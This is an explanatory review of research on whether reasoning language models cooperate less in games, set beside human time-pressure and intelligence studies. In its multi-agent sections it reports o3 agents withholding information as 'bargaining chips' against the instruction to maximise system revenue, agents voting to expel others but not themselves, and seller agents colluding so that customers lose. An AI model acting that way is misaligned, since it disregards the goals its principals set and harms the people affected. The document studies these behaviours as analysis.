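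Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether imitating reasoning traces makes a model less cooperative. They would fine-tune two copies of one chat model on the same mathematics problems, one with full reasoning traces and the other with only the final answers. If the copy trained on the traces cooperated less, even when it had to answer immediately, imitation would be a plausible cause.

### The missing experiment

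Nobody appears to have run a controlled test of the main hypothesis. Such a test would start with one chat model that cooperates in long games and responds sensibly to payoffs. Researchers would train one copy by reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. They would train a second on the same problems with random scores, to measure how much behaviour drifts through training alone. They could train a third on repeated games with a partner who reciprocates.

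At regular intervals, each copy would play the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent it is told plays grim trigger, at continuation probabilities of 0.8 (above the threshold for cooperation) and 0.3 (below it). If training on mathematics makes a model greedier, the mathematics-trained copy should begin to defect at 0.8, while the copy with random scores should not. If the mathematics-trained copy defects more only at 0.3, it has become better at working out the game. Running the same tests with the chain of thought switched off would show whether the change depends on reasoning before each move.

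Large developers could do part of this without training anything new, because they can save versions of their models before and after each stage. Testing those versions would also show whether results from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer apply to the ones people use.

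## Do people also become greedier when they think longer?

People probably become only slightly greedier, if at all, when they think longer about a single decision. In repeated games, groups with higher intelligence scores cooperate more. Li and Shirado nevertheless write that reasoning models "parallel human cognitive tendencies in cooperation". They took most of their title from a study of people in single-round games, *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak (2012). A large replication did not reproduce that study's main experimental result.

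### Ten seconds to decide

Rand, Greene and Nowak found that people who decided faster in a public goods game contributed more. To see whether speed was the cause, they told some students to decide within 10 seconds and others to wait at least 10 seconds. Among the students who followed these instructions, those told to decide quickly contributed 15.3 percentage points more of their money. Li and Shirado copied the game for GPT-4o, with four players and a doubled pool.

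Rand and his co-authors attribute this to habits people learn in daily life. People usually deal with the same partners again, who can reward or punish them, so cooperation tends to benefit them and becomes automatic. In an anonymous game played once, people in a hurry follow this habit, but with time to think they notice that free-riding has no consequences.

In this theory, people who think longer correctly notice that there are no later rounds, while people who decide quickly act as if there were some, so the difference doesn't come from a short planning horizon. By the same logic, reflection shouldn't reduce cooperation in a long game with partners who reciprocate, because cooperating is then in a player's own interest.

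The link between speed and generosity could also come from differences between people. *Spontaneous cooperation for prosocials, but not for proselfs* again found that faster decisions went with larger contributions, but only among people who already cared about others' payoffs. They may decide quickly because they find the choice easy. Comparisons between separately trained models have the same problem. Li and Shirado report that o1 took 25.9 seconds on average and GPT-4o took 1.85, but the two models differ in much more than speed.

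### The replication in 21 laboratories

Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the time-pressure experiment with 3,596 participants in 12 countries. Each participant received $4 or a similar amount in local currency. The table shows how many percentage points more the hurried group contributed than the delayed group:

| Participants included | Original experiment | Replication |
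| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 8.6 | −0.4 |
| Only those who kept to the time limit | 15.3 | 10.4 |
| Only those who understood the payoffs | – | −0.6 |
| Only those new to such games | – | −2.2 |

The result depends almost entirely on whether the analysis includes people who answered outside the time limits. In the replication, 65.9 per cent of the hurried group answered too late, while 7.5 per cent of the delayed group answered too early. Excluding them removes many slow people from the hurried group but few people from the delayed group. If slow people are less generous to begin with, the hurried group will look more generous even if time pressure had no effect.

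At the University of Copenhagen, the exclusions reversed the result. Before them, the average contribution was 53.5 per cent of participants' money in the hurried group and 61.0 per cent in the delayed group. Afterwards, the averages were 73.3 and 60.0 per cent. The 65 hurried participants who answered late had contributed only about 41 per cent on average.

Rand (2017), in *Reflections on the Time-Pressure Cooperation Registered Replication Report*, defends excluding people who answered late, arguing that they did not decide under time pressure and so including them dilutes any real effect. The upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the whole sample is 1.86 points. If time pressure affected only the 34.1 per cent who answered in time, the true effect on them could be as large as 1.86/0.341, or about 5.5 points.

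But that calculation also counts against the larger estimate, because even 5.5 points is only about half of the 10.4 points that remain after the exclusions. Time pressure could have caused the whole difference only if it made the late participants about 6 points less generous. Rand suggests this could have happened because of a countdown, which the replication had added at Rand's suggestion. People who saw it reach zero may have become annoyed or started to think harder. Rand acknowledges that this explanation came after the results.

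Rand also looked for signs of selection bias. The difference was still 11.8 points after controlling for traits such as trust and experience with similar games, so those traits don't explain it. Excluding late participants also tended to increase the difference most in laboratories where the whole-sample effect was already largest, as one would expect if the exclusions revealed a real effect. These checks make selection bias somewhat less likely, but they can't rule out selection on something the questionnaires didn't measure, such as how easy a person found this choice. Rand accepts that the replication is ambiguous about whether time pressure has any effect.

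Three experiments in *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* (Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester, 2014), based on another of the original time-pressure studies, found no significant effect of time pressure on cooperation, even among people who obeyed the time limits.

### An effect of instructions to trust one's emotions

Researchers have tried other ways to make people rely on intuition, such as giving them something to memorise while they decide. *The Intuitive Cooperation Hypothesis Revisited* (Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues, 2020) combined 82 experiments with 29,087 participants in total, including those who hadn't followed the instructions. Encouraging intuition raised cooperation by 2.2 percentage points on average.

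Most of this came from six experiments in which people were told to rely on emotion over reason, or the reverse. The average difference in those experiments was about 15 points. Without them, the average effect was 1 point and not statistically significant. An experiment would need about 50,000 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small. Kvarven and colleagues also found no clear sign that effects were larger in studies where more people followed the instructions, which weakens Rand's argument about dilution.

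The emotion experiments may have worked because participants guessed what the researchers wanted. They could have taken an instruction to use their heart as a request to be nice, and one to use their brain as a request to calculate personal gain. Li and Shirado's request for numbered reasoning steps could have had a similar effect on GPT-4o.

The evidence on simple giving is no stronger. *Altruism, fast and slow?* (2020) found no overall effect of intuition in dictator games. In Li and Shirado's dictator game, by contrast, every reasoning model gave less than its non-reasoning counterpart.

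### Intelligence and repeated games

In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) studied games in which players can lose future cooperation by defecting. They measured participants' intelligence and, two days later, had them play in groups of either higher or lower scorers. The groups were otherwise very similar. Participants played many games with different partners from their own group, and each game ended at a random point.

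In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. A lone defector got 50 and a lone cooperator 12. Defecting against a cooperator therefore gained only 2 points in that round, and grim trigger could sustain cooperation at any continuation probability of at least (50 − 48)/(50 − 25), or 0.08. At a continuation probability of 0.75, for example, the expected total against grim trigger is 192 points for cooperating and 125 for defecting.

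Higher intelligence greatly increased cooperation in the long run. The personality traits agreeableness and conscientiousness had only temporary effects.

Proto and colleagues attribute much of the difference to errors in following a strategy. They draw on research into "goal neglect", in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it. In one task, people read out letters on the right of a screen until a minus sign tells them to switch to the left. Those with lower intelligence scores more often ignore the sign. Similarly, a player in a repeated game might intend to keep cooperating but take the larger payoff in the current round.

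If this explanation is correct, intelligence should matter most in games that offer such a temptation. Proto and colleagues compared four games:

| Game | Cooperative arrangement | Immediate effect of departing from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both cooperate | Gain of 2 |
| Battle of the sexes with compromise | Both compromise | Gain of 4 |
| Stag hunt | Both choose the joint project | Loss of 23 |
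| Battle of the sexes | Take turns getting the better outcome | Loss of 25 or 48 |

They predicted that intelligence would affect cooperation in the first two games. In the other two, a player who departs from the arrangement loses points immediately, so intelligence should make little difference once the players have coordinated. Intelligence did have a strong effect where short-term gains conflicted with long-term losses. This is almost the opposite of "calculated greed", since players with lower intelligence scores were more prone to short-horizon play.

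*Facing the Grim Truth*, an experiment in which people played against computer programs, also linked cognitive differences to how often people made errors, while other personal differences predicted a lasting bias towards cooperation. Because the opponents were programs, this result can't depend on participants being matched with more intelligent people.

However, high intelligence doesn't guarantee cooperation. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* found that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Players with higher scores were less trusting of partners with lower scores. A capable player may defect because it expects the other to make mistakes, much as some language models defect because they make pessimistic predictions about their opponents.

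These studies also compare people with different abilities and don't vary how long the same person thinks. They show that better reasoning can go with more cooperation, but not that giving someone more time to think would make them more cooperative.

### How people play games of known length

When people know which round is last, backward induction implies that they should defect in every round, but they usually learn to cooperate in early rounds and defect in later ones. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2018) reanalysed data on 340 people from five earlier experiments and reported a new one. Participants played the whole repeated game many times, with a new partner each time.

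At first, many people switched back and forth between cooperation and defection. With experience, they settled on cooperating until a certain round, as long as their partner did too, and defecting from then on. They then learned something like backward induction, with the first defection gradually moving earlier from one game to the next.

In the earlier experiments, average cooperation rose with experience when games had more than eight rounds and fell when they had fewer. In long games, players learned to stop defecting pointlessly in early rounds. They also learned to start defecting sooner near the end, but this had a smaller effect on average cooperation. Embrey and colleagues simulated players with much more experience and found that cooperation could persist.

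Longer games might produce more cooperation because people find it hard to reason backwards through many rounds. Embrey and colleagues give more weight to another explanation, that cooperation is worth more when players can benefit from it for more rounds. With the usual payoffs, for example, the patient plan described earlier beats constant defection in a ten-round game if the chance of meeting a grim-trigger player is above one in 19. In a four-round game, the chance has to be above one in seven.

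To separate the two explanations, Embrey and colleagues compared games of different lengths, with payoffs chosen to keep the value of cooperation the same. First-round cooperation stayed similar, so the number of rounds by itself didn't seem to matter much. People also seem to understand how the announced ending affects others. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players to predict their partners' moves. The predictions were generally accurate and developed differently in games with known and unknown endings.

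GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro cooperated for much of a game and defected at the end, so they played somewhat like experienced people. The small open-weight models that Jung and colleagues tested often defected early or went back and forth, which looks more like beginners' play than careful calculation.

### Could models and people share a cause?

Li and Shirado's parallel between people and reasoning models holds at most for games played once, and even there the effects differ greatly in size. The largest estimate of time pressure's effect on human cooperation is about 15 percentage points, and it may be mostly selection bias. In the same type of public goods game, o1 cooperated 76 percentage points less often than GPT-4o.

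The human explanation also doesn't transfer easily to models, because it depends on people having learned from experience that cooperation benefits them. GPT-4o learned from text and human preferences, which could teach it what a considerate answer looks like without teaching it when cooperation is beneficial. If it had the cooperative habit that the human explanation describes, it should cooperate at least as readily in the harmony game, where cooperation always earns more, but in de Melo and colleagues' experiment it often didn't.

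Li and Shirado note that the interpretation of the human result is disputed and that AI need not follow human patterns. A model could just as well show "spontaneous greed and calculated giving", taking the immediate gain at first and cooperating after considering the consequences.

Goal neglect may be a closer human counterpart to what Jung and colleagues saw in Qwen3-8B, which had the goal of maximising its total score but calculated payoffs only for the current round. The resemblance is only in behaviour. A person who neglects a goal fails to apply a rule they know, whereas Qwen3-8B may never have inferred that its opponent would respond to its moves.

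## Does the pattern appear in tasks richer than simple games?

The pattern appears only partly in richer tasks. In longer tasks with messages, shared resources and delayed returns, language models still often fail to cooperate when everyone would benefit. But reasoning models don't consistently do worse than others, and extended reasoning helped more groups survive in one simulated fishery. The failures also have more causes than in two-choice games. Some agents withhold help they could give without any loss to themselves so that they can bargain with it, and others destroy a resource through a single arithmetic error.

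### Refusing to help when help is free

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, designed a simulation in which agents lose nothing by helping each other. Ten copies of one model work for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. Each starts with a different share of 100 pieces of information, such as sales figures or a department's budget. Each agent always has two open tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. In every round, agents can request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as they like. A sender keeps its own copy, and a public directory shows who holds what.

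A finished task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it, but the prompt tells every agent to cooperate and maximise the whole system's revenue. The best policy is simple. Each agent requests everything it lacks, sends everything others request, and submits finished tasks immediately. A program that followed this policy completed 204 tasks on average. The table shows what share of that total each model achieved, and also covers two variations in which software took over either the requesting or the sending.

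| Model | Model does everything | Software requests | Software sends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

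Reasoning models ranked near both the top and the bottom. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best and o3 second worst, while GPT-4.1-mini, a non-reasoning model, came last. General ability didn't predict the results either. Yadav and colleagues did not compare any model with reasoning on and off.

o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini did very well when software sent the pieces for them, so they were able to request information and submit tasks. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models were holding information back. For o3, the notes that agents wrote before acting support this. About 39 per cent of them mentioned withholding, leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent wrote that a piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip".

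The conclusion is less convincing for o3-mini. In the ordinary version it answered 94.6 per cent of requests, and only 0.1 per cent of its notes contained such language. Its output fell by two thirds when software wrote the requests, which shouldn't happen if unwillingness to share was the main problem. The software asked the listed holders for every missing piece in every round, so o3-mini may have struggled with the number of messages.

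### Why selfishness doesn't explain it

Unlike defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, withholding information here earns an agent nothing. An agent's own revenue depends only on the tasks it submits, so an agent that maximises this round's payoff has no reason either to send a piece of information or to keep it. Since the agents are instructed to maximise the system's revenue, they should send it.

An agent that looks further ahead may have reason to withhold a piece, hoping to trade it for something it needs later. o3's talk of bargaining chips is therefore closer to misguided long-term planning than to short-horizon optimisation. The plan works badly among ten copies of o3, because progress stalls if each waits for another to send first.

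The agents could also be slowing each other down to finish ahead on revenue, which the prompt lists for every agent. When Yadav and colleagues hid the revenue figures, along with public messages and the agents' earlier notes, GPT-5-mini's output rose from 79 to 117 tasks. o3's rose only from 34 to 42, which is within the margin of error.

The model o3 submitted only 44.6 per cent of the tasks for which it already held all four pieces. Submitting the rest would have raised both its own revenue and the group's, so neither self-interest nor concern for the group explains why it didn't.

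A bonus of $1,000 for each piece sent raised o3's output from 34 to 100 tasks, while spelling out the best policy raised it to 63. The larger effect of the bonus suggests that o3 gave weight to its own revenue despite the instruction. However, an agent trying to maximise the system's revenue might also have counted the bonuses towards it.

### More rounds, but no more willingness to share

Yadav and colleagues also ran the task for 10 and 30 rounds. The prompt always stated the total. The models completed the following numbers of tasks:

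| Model | 10 rounds | 20 rounds | 30 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 80.0 |
| o3-mini | 54.8 | 102.8 | 154.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 65.8 | 75.2 | 122.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.6 | 84.4 | 215.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.6 | 161.0 | 261.6 |
| Best policy | 100.0 | 204.0 | 314.0 |

With three times as many rounds, o3 completed about five times as many tasks, and its share of the possible total rose from 15 to 25 per cent. This gain more likely came from accumulated information than from greater cooperation. Because senders keep their copies, more agents hold each piece as time goes on, and later tasks need fewer requests. The number of messages o3 sent per finished task fell from 44 to 19, while the share of requests it answered stayed at about half at every length (52, 48 and 51 per cent).

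These figures are noisy. The result for o3 at 30 rounds has a margin of error of 25 tasks either way. DeepSeek-R1 achieved 76, 41 and 68 per cent of the possible total at the three lengths, with no obvious reason for the dip at the middle length.

The study also reports that efficiency collapsed in teams of 20 agents, but this seems to result from a change in how efficiency was measured. For ten agents, efficiency is the share of ready tasks that agents submitted. The figures for 20 agents match finished tasks divided by 400, roughly the most a team that size could complete. Output per agent is a fairer comparison. From ten agents to 20, it rose from 3.4 to 3.7 tasks for o3 and fell from 16.1 to 14.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it halved for DeepSeek-R1.

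### Sharing a fishery

In GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, agents can destroy the resource they depend on. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how the agents alternate between harvesting and free discussion for at most 12 rounds. The resource is typically a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish, and whatever remains after a harvest doubles, up to that limit.

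Five agents can therefore take 10 tons each in every round without shrinking the stock. If four of them do so, the fifth could empty the lake by taking the remaining 60 tons. If all five keep to 10 tons, each gets 120 tons over 12 rounds. A selfish agent therefore gains by emptying the lake only if it expects fewer than six more rounds, or expects the others to empty it first. If the agents know which round is the last, however, backward induction again leads to grabbing early.

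Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) note in *Draining the Energy Commons* that most groups of language models in the original 2024 study failed to preserve the resource. Often, one agent took more than the whole group could safely harvest. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, found that this happened in at most 1.08 per cent of harvests by newer models.

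Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen 3.5 122B. The agents could also write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. The laws could limit catches, move resources or expel members. In the harshest version, the lake's capacity shrank until it yielded 28 tons a round. Each agent needed 7 tons to survive, so the lake could feed only four of the five agents.

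Under these conditions, extended reasoning made the groups more successful. The share of groups that lasted all 12 rounds with nobody starving rose from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent, and the share of rounds in which a group overfished fell from 57.7 to 35.0 per cent. This conflicts with the 2025 finding that reasoning makes models worse at sustaining a common good.

All 11 successful groups with reasoning had reduced their membership, though, and expelled members didn't count as starved, so generosity doesn't explain their success. Smaller groups also fish less, which accounts for some of the fall in overfishing. The 15 groups with reasoning that reached round 12, including four in which someone starved, had an average of 2.2 members left, although the lake could have fed four.

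The effect also varied by model. Five of the eight succeeded more often with reasoning, and GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano each went from zero successes to three in five runs. Qwen 3.5 Flash did worse with reasoning, as its groups lasted 2.8 rounds on average, compared with 10.4 without it.

Agents were much more willing to sacrifice others than themselves. Qwen 3.5 122B agents voted for a law they had written 85 per cent of the time when it turned out to expel another agent, but only 3 per cent of the time when it turned out to expel them. In a separate test with a fixed law and severe scarcity, adding one sentence about duty to the community raised agents' approval of their own removal to 91 per cent, while a sentence about self-interest kept it at 2.5 per cent. Because the results varied so much with the wording, it is hard to infer a stable degree of selfishness from any single prompt.

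When the groups began with a shared treasury of 100 units, 27.5 per cent succeeded, the same rate as with reasoning, and ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. In a lake with plenty of fish, 75.0 per cent of groups succeeded when they could pass laws, compared with 52.5 per cent when they could not. This difference fits the good results of binding contracts in small games, but it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

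### A fishery that lasts 120 rounds

In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim for ten times the usual length. They switched off thinking mode in their model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and the agents could not exchange messages. The experiment shows that models can ruin a resource without built-in reasoning, but it can't show what such reasoning does over a long game.

In the 12-round version, the agents' goal was to maximise their long-run harvest. With a standard prompt, the resource lasted an average of 5.6 rounds when the story was about a fishery, 2.6 when it was about a pasture and 1.4 when it was about river pollution. The arithmetic was identical in all three, so an agent that had worked out the game would have behaved the same way each time.

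With the model's thinking mode off, Yuan and colleagues then varied what the agents had to write before choosing, and this changed survival a great deal. In their own method, each agent had to work out from the shared situation how the group should divide the resource, and survival rose from 26.5 to 85.2 per cent of the 12 rounds. In three other methods, agents had to predict one another's behaviour. Yuan and colleagues argue that an agent that expects others to harvest heavily will harvest first. That fits one of the three methods, under which survival fell to 16.4 per cent, but survival under the other two was higher than with the standard prompt.

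Over 120 rounds, groups using the new method preserved the fishery almost to the end and then emptied it. That is the best plan when everyone knows which round is last, since leftover fish are worthless. In the other two stories, half of the groups had lost the resource by round 12 for the pasture and round 28 for pollution. The cause was usually a single round in which agents divided the whole pool among themselves instead of only half.

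Even rare mistakes of this kind can cause a collapse. If every group has about a 2.4 per cent chance of a fatal slip in each round, half of all pools will be destroyed by round 28. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma can recover from a mistaken defection, but a group that empties its lake has nothing left to harvest. Occasional errors therefore do much more damage in long tasks of this kind than in the simple games, and a collapse is weaker evidence of greed.

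### Draining an energy reserve

The best evidence for short-horizon behaviour in a richer task comes from the energy simulation by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues. Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3 shared a reserve that refilled over time. Each agent's goal was to keep its own electricity running. Agents could store energy, cut their demand or draw on the reserve, but they could not communicate or see one another's past withdrawals.

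All three models preserved the reserve when it could refill fast enough to meet demand and drained it when it couldn't. In the harshest condition, demand was 1.2 times the reserve's maximum refill rate. Requests over the first 12 rounds averaged 1.21 times that rate, but varied between models from 1.04 to 1.48. On average, then, the agents asked for about as much as they needed at the time and made no allowance for later rounds.

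Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that selfish users would sustain the reserve if they gave each round 95 per cent of the weight of the one before, so selfishness alone doesn't explain the models' behaviour. It looked more like that of selfish users who care less about the future, a pattern the researchers call "impatient optimisation".

However, only the outcome matches. Agents that misunderstood how the reserve refills, or expected the others to drain it, could have produced the same decline. The experiment varied the refill rate and not the amount of reasoning, so it also can't show whether reasoning made the models more or less patient.

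### Larger groups and delayed returns

In a large group, even a far-sighted player has little selfish reason to hold back. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a shared resource in which heavy extraction initially earns 4 points and restraint earns 2. If one player extracts heavily once and everyone shows restraint afterwards, that player gains 2 extra points immediately. Under the game's growth rule, the player later loses about 0.7 points from the damage to the stock in a group of four, but only 0.03 in a group of 64. A selfish player benefits from restraint only if the others would react to its choice, and here players see only how many of them showed restraint.

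Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote strategies for this and two other 20-round games, using low reasoning effort. Some prompts asked for selfish strategies and others for collective ones. Willis and colleagues then simulated users who copy whoever earns more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and total payoffs were low. Tewolde and colleagues found that selection had the opposite effect in repeated games, but their games had only two or three players, so their result may not extend to large populations of agents.

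*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) includes a game in which a project pays nothing until agents have contributed enough. Ten agents can each contribute up to 20 tokens a round, and once total contributions reach 800, every agent receives 40 tokens in each remaining round. If all ten contribute fully, they reach the threshold in four rounds, and two rounds of rewards repay each agent's 80 tokens.

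A player who considers only the current round would never contribute before the threshold, but a far-sighted selfish player might not either. If the other nine contribute fully whatever happens, they reach 800 in round five without the tenth. The tenth player would have to spend 80 tokens to get the reward one round earlier, and that gain is worth only 40. Free-riding in such a game therefore isn't evidence of a short planning horizon unless the player believes that the project depends on its contribution.

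*The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports that Qwen2.5-7B free-rode in a similar game and never got the project going, while Llama3-8B succeeded. The paper credits Qwen with "high reasoning capability", but neither is a reasoning model, so the experiment is not evidence that training for reasoning causes free-riding.

Its findings on communication are more useful. Agents cooperated more, and more steadily, when they promised specific amounts, but vague slogans helped little. When an agent promises 15 tokens, the others can work out whether the group can reach the threshold and check afterwards whether the agent kept its word. Agents can't build trust this way in two-choice games without messages.

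### Agreements that harm customers

When the agents are competing sellers, cooperation may be the concern. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite 2024 research in which language models colluded or divided up markets without being explicitly told to.

In the production game described earlier, for example, two copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro both cut their output, and customers lose more than three times what the firms gain. The cut raises the two firms' combined profit by about 6. Given the game's demand curve, it also raises the profit margin on each unit from 5 to 7.5. Customers' total benefit, the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, falls from 50 to about 28.

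A model that maximised only the current round's profit would have broken this agreement immediately by producing more, and customers would have paid less. Training models to plan further ahead could help them preserve a fishery, but could also make them better at maintaining a cartel.
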